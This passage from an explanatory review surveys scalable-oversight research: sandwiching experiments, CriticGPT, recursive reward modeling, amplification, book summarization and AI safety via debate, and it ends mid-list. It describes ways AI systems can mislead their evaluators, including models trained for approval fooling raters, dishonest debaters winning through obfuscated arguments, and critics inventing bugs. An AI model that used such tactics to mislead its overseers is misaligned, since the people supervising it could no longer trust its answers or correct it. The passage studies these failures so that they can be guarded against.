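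Summaries have no answer key, so Saunders and colleagues had to rely on people's opinions of what counted as a flaw. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used questions with known answers in an experiment based on sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021.

Sandwiching uses a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Their position resembles that of people supervising a model more capable than any human expert, except that experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

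Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, simplified the design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and from QuALITY, where participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter chat model trained with RLHF to be helpful. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

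| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone. However, each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out one from each group who had done better without help than the model did. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible with questions that no one can answer. They were also overconfident. On the exam questions, only 81% of the group answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were correct.

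*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone without any skill at judging the model's claims, but it stops working once the model can answer every question the person can. The lower accuracy after longer conversations isn't conclusive evidence, because people may also talk to the model for longer when a question is hard.

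Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, in which participants knew that the model (GPT-4) was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 participants answered questions outside most people's knowledge, and half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments improved accuracy when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In the second, participants checked the model's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

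An assistant can therefore make people more accurate without making them good at noticing when it is wrong. RRM depends on people catching these errors, because the evaluator's mistakes become part of the next agent's reward.

### CriticGPT

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation, and Bowman and colleagues used a general chat assistant. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) came closer to the original proposal by using RLHF to train a model specifically to help evaluators. Their model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that looked for errors in code written by ChatGPT.

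Raters can't easily judge a critique of code if they don't know what is wrong with the code. OpenAI therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and explain each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code to train the reward model. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

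After training, a search generated 28 critiques for each answer and picked the one that maximized

reward model score + λ × number of passages flagged

where λ is a constant that the researchers could adjust. A higher λ favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more trivial complaints and invented bugs.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases for code with naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% for code with inserted bugs. By a rough extrapolation, a model without the critique training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs.

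CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. These joint reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore seem to have helped mainly by removing false claims, which is consistent with their often deleting the model's comments and less often adding new ones.

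OpenAI also tried a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped, since the 24% seems to cover only answers that it had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted criticisms that were plausible but false.

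McAleese and colleagues did not train ChatGPT on assisted ratings to test whether it would write better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but they warned that a critic may introduce new biases into the ratings, and that training on these could make the policy worse if they are consistent.

Later work has tried other ways to supervise critics. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic learns by reinforcement learning while the model it criticizes stays fixed. The first stage of training uses a rule-based reward to teach the critic to tell good answers from bad ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that rewards critiques for resembling human-written ones. Similarity to human critiques was about 86% accurate as a measure of quality, and the errors made training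 unstable.

Inserted bugs and rule-based rewards both let the trainer check whether a critique is right. When a task has neither, someone has to judge the critique itself. If that is too hard for a person alone, under RRM another assistant would help.

### Critics of critics

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues suggested training such assistants, which they called "critiquers of critiquers". In 2024, McAleese and colleagues described their critic as still "only the first step" of RRM. They did not know when a further step would be appropriate, or whether critiques would work for RRM at all.

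Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misled evaluators, tested longer chains of critiques in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Two people each answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic compares the two answers and gives their own answer. A second-order critic does the same with two critiques, and a third-order critic with two second-order critiques.

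In the first experiment, 32 university graduates produced all the answers and critiques. On mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for second-order critiques and 94% for third-order critiques. On an English exam, the corresponding figures were 49%, 58%, 61% and 67%.

Much of the improvement in mathematics came from combining more people's work. A third-order critique takes about as much effort as seven plain answers, and a majority vote among seven plain answers was 86% accurate. For the same effort, a vote among second-order critiques was 91% accurate, so the third level added less than three percentage points, or fewer than two questions out of 64. In English, a vote among plain answers was only 57% accurate, so the critiques themselves contributed more.

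The second experiment was closer to RRM. Models wrote the answers and the critiques, and people judged only the last stage. The questions were hard enough that the models did better than participants working alone. The table shows how often the participants reached the correct answer.

| Task and model | No help | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-order critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
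| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In ten of the twelve assisted cases, participants were more accurate than the model outputs they were judging, by up to 8.6 points. But the last level lowered their accuracy in three of the four rows. These changes amount to only one to five questions in a set of 64, so they are better evidence that the extra level brought no reliable gain than that it did harm.

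When models also did the judging, critiques rarely improved on the original answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues looked at how models compared two answers to questions they often got wrong. Qwen2.5 14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong, and the figures for higher-order critiques were similar. A judge like this passes most mistakes on to the next level, so errors accumulate, as Leike and colleagues worried they would. However, the models were small and not specially trained as critics, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models or trained critics.

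None of these experiments completed a full cycle of RRM. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. each trained an assistant and showed that it helped people evaluate model outputs, but neither team used the assisted judgments to train the next agent. Wen, Lou et al. tried three levels of critique without training any models. The closest attempt at the whole procedure may be OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing books, which Saunders et al. describe as a variant of RRM. Apart from that project, there seems to be no published case of people using one trained assistant to train a second, then the second to train a third.

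## Amplification: building an answer from easier questions

Amplification uses AI assistance earlier than recursive reward modeling does. The AI helps a person work out an answer rather than judge a finished one, and then learns to give that answer by itself.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or take in enough information to judge someone else's attempt. People could wait years to see how a policy turned out, but a model trained on such results would learn very slowly.

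### The cycle

The paper calls the human expert H and the model X. Each round has four steps:

1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that answer directly when it receives the original question.

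The next round uses the improved X. The last step, distillation, trains one model to produce directly what a slower process produces. X learns only the final answer, so it may reach it in a completely different way from H.

At the start, X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those first. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones that X has learned, and X learns the harder ones too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H. With two subquestions per question, ten levels of splitting produce 1,024 questions at the bottom, and twenty produce about a million. No one carries out all that work, because each round splits a question only once.

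Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how the expert, H, splits questions and combines answers. This saves H's time because the model produces most of the training data in H's place.

### Applying a permutation 63 times

One of the paper's test problems uses a permutation, a table that sends each of 64 items to a different one of the 64 positions. The question is where an item ends up after k applications of the table, for k up to 63. H can look up one entry of the table at a time and follows this rule, where σ stands for one application:

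σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

H can find where item 7 is after 63 applications with two questions and one lookup instead of 63 lookups. H first asks X where item 7 is after 31 applications. Suppose X answers 40. H then asks where item 40 is after another 31 applications, and X answers 12. H looks up 12 in the table and finds 55, so X is trained to answer "55" to the original question.

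This works only if X can already handle 31 applications, which H splits into two runs of 15 and one lookup. In the same way, handling 15 requires that X can already handle 7, and handling 7 requires that it can handle 3. H can answer questions about 2 or 3 applications with lookups alone. X therefore learns to handle 2–3 applications first, then 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and finally 32–63.

Errors can also pass from one stage to the next, since each answer depends on two answers from the stage below. If X were right 99% of the time at the first stage and later stages added no errors of their own, accuracy at the last stage would be 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy at each stage was slightly lower than at the one before. But X kept training on the easy questions while it learned the hard ones, so its errors on the easy questions kept shrinking.

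### Results without a person

The paper tested five problems of this kind. The last column of the table shows how many times the training process called on H.

| Problem | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where is an item after k applications? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Find the values of those two | 6,000 |
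| Labeled groups | What is the label of the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

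Amplification solved all five problems. Compared with a baseline model trained directly on the correct answers, it required at worst a modest increase in training steps and about twice the computation per question. The baseline needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn to solve the problems, whereas amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to H to learn how to split them.

However, H was an algorithm that the researchers had written by hand. It always split the problem correctly, and its lookups always returned the truth. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments do show that training was stable on these problems, even though a model that helps produce its own training targets could keep reinforcing its early mistakes.

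### Imitation or approval

Amplification fits the description "keeps a human-derived reward" least well of the three proposals, because the 2018 experiments use no reward. X is trained by supervised learning to predict an answer, with no comparisons of outputs and no reward model to score them.

The paper contrasts this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by searching for better moves and then training itself to play them directly. The two training methods are similar, but the rules of the game determine whether AlphaZero has won, while in amplification only the way H splits questions and combines answers defines the goal.

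The training signal can still come from humans. In one of the paper's examples, a person compares two designs for a city's transit system by asking about their usefulness, costs and risks. To combine the answers, the person must decide how much extra cost a benefit is worth, and X would learn those value judgments along with the facts. Yet Christiano later wrote that the human was not really essential. He thought amplification might well start from a simple core of sound reasoning instead.

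The 2018 experiments still differ from RLHF because they train X by supervised learning, without using judgments of its outputs as a reward. Christiano and colleagues considered this a simplification. For many important applications, they expected to learn a reward function from the amplified expert and train X to maximize it.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, names the two versions. In imitative amplification, the model learns to copy the answers a person gives with the model's help. In approval-based amplification, the person scores the model's answers, again with the model's help, and the model learns to earn high scores.

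| Method | What the person produces | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RLHF | Judgments of outputs, without help | A reward model's score |
| Imitative amplification | Answers, with help | The answers |
| Approval-based amplification | Scores for outputs, with help | The scores |
| RRM | Judgments of outputs, with help | A reward model's score |

If a reward model learns to predict the assisted person's scores, approval-based amplification becomes RLHF with an assisted evaluator. Hubinger describes RRM as amplification with reward modeling as its distillation step. In his account, RRM still differs from approval-based amplification because it can reward a long series of actions for its outcome, while approval covers one step at a time.

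The choice between imitation and approval affects safety as well as how the method is classified. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, imitative amplification would produce the answers of an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger considers this easier to reason about than a tree that also contains models trained to please their overseers. Training for approval gives a model an incentive to fool the person, so evaluators may again be misled. But people can often recognize good ideas they would never have had, and a model trained only to imitate people has no incentive to offer them.

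The researchers behind these proposals described the relationship between them differently. In an online discussion of the RRM paper, Leike said his team had understood amplification to mean training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, which they saw as quite different from RRM. He added that Christiano seemed to use the word so broadly that it covered RRM, debate and even AlphaGo, and that it wasn't obvious what it left out.

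Christiano replied that he meant a general framework in which one procedure makes an agent more capable and another, distillation, trains a faster agent from the result. He thought RRM fitted this framework, although Leike's team had developed it mostly independently. Debate did not obviously fit, but he and Irving expected debate and amplification to either both work or both fail.

Leike's narrower sense of the term matches the 2018 experiments, which used imitation instead of a reward. In Christiano's broader sense, RLHF is one way to carry out distillation.

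### Summarizing whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) combined task decomposition with learning from human feedback. The project, which Leike and Christiano managed at OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. The books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once.

A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. This usually took three rounds of combining. Each input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide context from the story so far.

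For each of these small tasks, the model first learned to imitate summaries written by labelers and was then trained with standard RLHF. When labelers judged a higher-level summary, they read only the summaries it was based on. Having them read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

Wu and colleagues call their method a specific form of iterated amplification. They also say it counts as RRM if one regards the lower-level summaries as help for the evaluator. They never distilled the whole process into a single model that reads a book and summarizes it, though the original proposal included a distillation step.

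The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the model could not have seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

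The RLHF model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* covers the financial crisis, health care reform and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but omits Obama's childhood and early career. The highest-rated summary from a model trained only by imitation abruptly introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves on to Middle East policy.

The largest RLHF models got clearly higher ratings than the imitation-only model, though they had also trained on much more data. In a smaller, fairer experiment on short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and labelers made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. For this task, at least, approval was a more efficient signal than imitation once the model was reasonably good.

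Training on the upper levels gave disappointing results. Training on only the opening passages of each book, plus one summary that combined them, worked about as well as training at every level. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the version before it. Much of the project's success therefore seems to have come from RLHF on short texts, which carried over to the higher levels with little feedback there.

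Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons: mistakes in lower summaries accumulate on the way up, and each round of training changes the summaries that the next level receives, so the model keeps facing material unlike what it trained on. The form of the feedback adds another difficulty, because a labeler who hasn't read the book will reward a summary for faithfully repeating a mistake from a lower one. Ratings of whole-book summaries were indeed much lower than ratings of the individual steps.

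Some failures came from splitting the book into parts. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its output described a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter. Growing resentment between two characters may show only in signs too small for any chapter summary to mention.

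### Do hard tasks come apart?

These failures illustrate the main objection to amplification, which is that many tasks do not divide into parts that someone can do or check without knowing the rest. Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied whether tasks can be divided this way under the name factored cognition.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Participants took turns working on programming problems, and each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

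A participant later explained the difference. On one problem about prime numbers, the notes called for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other problems, players inherited a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spent their whole turn reading it.

One of the organizers concluded that the experiment provided little evidence about the larger question, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay also differed from amplification in two important ways. The players worked one after another rather than handing out separate questions, and they had no trained model to answer the kinds of questions they had already learned to solve.

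Ought's *Factored Cognition* page lists later experiments in which people evaluated arguments about movie reviews one step at a time. Splitting up an evaluation is closer to what RLHF needs than splitting up the work of answering a question.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's result was predictable from ordinary working life. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide mental work well, but he thought they mostly do it badly, even when their employees are honest and want to help. In his example, a business owner and a lawyer together know everything needed to write a contract, but he expected a business owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better one.

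Wentworth accepted that some tasks divide well, as assembly lines show. But he argued that aligning AI by splitting up the problem requires almost every part of it to divide, and that one part that doesn't could ruin the plan. He also worried that if people in a large tree pass on whatever seems most urgent or convincing, a persuasive falsehood from far down could reach the top without anyone intending to deceive. He presented all this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered view was kinder.

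An engineer in the same discussion explained why the parts of a job are hard to separate. On one of his projects, the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and a problem with a chip could disappear once someone realized the customer's needs had been misunderstood. Finding such solutions usually required one person to know a lot about every part.

Defenders of amplification replied that copies of a model, unlike employees, would not compete for promotion, and that developers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy. Wentworth answered the first point by saying that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal. He accepted that developers could give every copy the same way of cooperating, but said that if so much depended on this, people should be testing it.

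One defender of amplification had also predicted the relay's poor result before anyone played. He expected ten-minute turns to make work on a hard problem more than fifty times slower, but still thought amplification might work. Because both sides expected the result, it does little to settle their disagreement.

Christiano and colleagues had given another answer in 2018, that amplification does not have to be efficient because the assisted expert only has to do somewhat better than a single copy of the model. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. The relay measured efficiency, so it doesn't refute this. But the answer assumes that small gains continue round after round, and the book summaries give reason to doubt this, since training at every level made them no better than training on the opening of each book.

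The objection is strongest against using amplification to produce every answer an advanced AI system gives, and weaker against using it to help an evaluator. The lawyer in Google DeepMind's contract example only has to judge the lines that a critic points to, even if no one could draft the contract a few lines at a time. But when a flaw depends on connections across the whole document, the evaluator faces the same problem as someone summarizing a mystery novel.

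### What became of amplification

According to Wentworth, by 2022 Christiano had moved on to more foundational research, while Ought was still trying to make splitting questions work with better interfaces and some machine learning. A forum's list of Ought's posts includes an April 2022 essay titled "Supervise Process, not Outcomes".

The idea of assisting the overseer lasted better than imitation in the large laboratories' plans. Under "amplified oversight" in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, the assisted person gives feedback on a model's outputs, as in the approval-based version of amplification. The laboratory's 2026 training experiment used debate.

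No one seems to have published a full run of the 2018 cycle in which people split up questions that are too hard for them and a model learns to imitate the combined answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people can coordinate copies of a model well enough to keep improving it on such tasks. They left testing this assumption for future work, and it remains largely untested.

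## Debate: the game, its reward and its theoretical guarantees

In amplification, a person must work out which subquestions to ask. Debate leaves that work to two competing models, each of which gains by pointing out the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for answers that a person can't judge even with an explanation, because a flaw may be too subtle to notice.

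### The game

The simplest version works like this:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each model states an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most that was true and useful.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on vacation. One model answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model has no argument left that could change the judge's mind.

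The judge never sees a full comparison of Alaska and Bali. A debate follows a single line of argument, so it can be short even when the complete case would be very long. For the same reason, a model that switches its answer from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because it has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

The models learn by self-play, as AlphaZero did. A model debates a copy of itself, and the verdict determines the reward. After training, a user can take the model's answer without running a debate. Neither model has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same answer.

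The safety argument depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model that gives a false answer will lose to a strong opponent and would do better by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped that both models would be honest at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. They also hoped that training would find such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained without safety measures. They said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

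### What debate keeps from RLHF

Debate keeps the RLHF loop and uses the judge's verdict as the human judgment. Irving and colleagues suggested saving the judge's time by having a reward model predict the verdict in most games. This model could be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

| | RLHF | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Outputs | Two answers and the argument about them |
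| What a reward model predicts | Which output the person prefers | Which debater the person declares the winner |
| How the policy earns reward | By scoring well | By beating an opponent |
| Why honesty should pay | The person recognizes a good output | The opponent exposes a bad one |

The opponent makes misleading the judge less profitable, because it earns reward by revealing mistakes that the judge might have missed.

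But the judge still decides who wins, so a model that gives a correct refutation loses if the judge doesn't believe it, and training then teaches the model to say something else. Irving and colleagues took this risk seriously because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training judges, or identifying the questions that people judge badly.

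### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, without language or human judges. Two debaters see the whole image, and each claims that it shows a particular digit. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen four or six. A debater can mislead the judge through its choice of pixels but can't misreport them.

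The judge is a neural network trained beforehand to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It picks the more likely of the two digits the debaters claim. One debater always claims the correct digit and the other a wrong one, so when the honest debater wins, honesty was the better strategy for that image.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
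|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment requires the liar to name its false digit at the start. Without it, the liar wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit. Debate with commitment raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Commitment accounts for about half of the six-pixel gain and more than two thirds of the four-pixel gain. The liar could still choose its best lie, because the researchers played out all nine wrong digits and counted a loss for the honest player if any of them succeeded.

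Most successful lies claimed that the image showed an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater couldn't show that the image was black where an 8 would be white. So the rules of a debate can help a liar by excluding the evidence that would refute the lie.

The debaters chose each pixel with a search program rather than a trained model. The program had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each choice. The experiment therefore shows that honesty has an advantage under strong play in this game, but not that training would produce such play.

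Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. A liar who says that a cat's green eye is a blade of grass must explain why there is no green above or below it. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they played the game only informally.

### From NP to PSPACE

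Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory to study the hardest questions that debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Theorists commonly treat this as a manageable amount of work.

A judge answering questions alone can solve problems in the class P. If someone else supplies an answer with evidence the judge can check, the judge can also solve problems in NP, such as the network round trip mentioned in the discussion of RRM. Irving and colleagues place single-agent reinforcement learning, including plain RLHF, at the NP level.

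Debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but no one has proved it.

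Debate can settle a question that the judge has no time to work through. Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 transactions, and the judge has time to check only one. One debater, the claimant, says the final balance is $9,200. The other, the challenger, disagrees.

The claimant states the balance after transaction 512. If the challenger accepts that figure, the error must come later. If not, it must come earlier. The claimant then states the balance at the middle of the disputed half, and the process repeats. If the claimant made its mistake at transaction 700, the disputed range shrinks like this:

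| Halving | Transactions still in dispute | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 700 | 1 |

The debaters now agree on the balance before transaction 700 and disagree on the balance after it, so the judge only has to do one sum. If the claimant was right all along, that sum confirms its figure, whichever halves the challenger disputed. Twenty halvings are enough for about a million transactions. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for any simulation whose individual steps are easy to check.

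### What the analogy assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The halving procedure also requires each step to have one definite result, so it doesn't work for simulations that involve chance. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results only as analogies and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

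The judge may also be unable to take in enough information. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which each argument reveals one fact and the judge draws the correct statistical conclusion from it. In this model, debate leads to the truth if each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, but it can fail with fewer turns.

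Suppose the question is whether 20 coin flips produced an even number of heads, and the judge can learn the results of only 10. Whichever 10 the debaters reveal, the chance of an even number remains 50%, so neither debater can move the judge toward the truth. In the ledger dispute, by contrast, the debaters could make claims about intermediate results and challenge each other's claims. Kovařík and Carey's simple model doesn't include such claims, so it understates how well richer debates can work.

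The ledger dispute also depends on the challenger knowing the right balance at every midpoint. That is a reasonable assumption for 1,024 transactions, but not for a computation too long for either debater to carry out, where a dishonest debater can gain an advantage.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute.

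They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a few errors. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the errors.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Anyone who could always tell which claim was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the search range, and no one knows a practical way to factor such numbers. Under the procedure that settled the ledger dispute, the honest debater therefore has to guess which claim is false.

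The judge can't easily detect the trick by checking steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, a judge who checks ten random steps will miss the error 99% of the time. A sound argument of the same length would also pass this check. In both cases, one debater says the argument is reliable, and the other says it probably contains an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been written out. In places, the judge had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favor the honest side.

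Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that would support the answer but has only about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

The problem greatly reduces what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. This shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is similar to NP but lets the checker use random choices. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by arguments short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. For example, an expert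 may know from long experience that an answer is right without being able to explain every step to a layperson.

They expected amplification to have the same weakness, since it also relies on splitting questions into smaller ones. But their evidence came from human debaters, so it doesn't show how often trained models would discover the tactic.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which the honest side doesn't need unlimited computing power. One debater writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

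The basic theorem of doubly-efficient debate covers any task of T steps that a patient person could check in full. The honest debater can win with effort proportional to T log T, only slightly more than doing the task, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge makes a fixed number of judgments, however large T is. The protocol is "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

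The RSA trick fails here because the dishonest debater would have to write out every check behind the claim "no factor below X", and there are far too many.

The basic theorem assumes that human judgment is perfectly consistent, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for judgments that vary. In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opponent objects, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

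This version requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to such probabilities. If every probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kε, where K measures how sensitive the task is. The number of judgments grows with K² but not with T, though it can still be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgment on a disputed step. These constants come from a proof rather than a practical design, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

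The main drawback is having to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of a computation that people can check may be far longer than the one a model uses, and may be too long for the model to produce. A programming model, for instance, would have to document every part of its code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The theorem also does not establish what happens when human judgments are wrong on some questions, rather than merely variable.

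### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting arguments into parts but gave the two models different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
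4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

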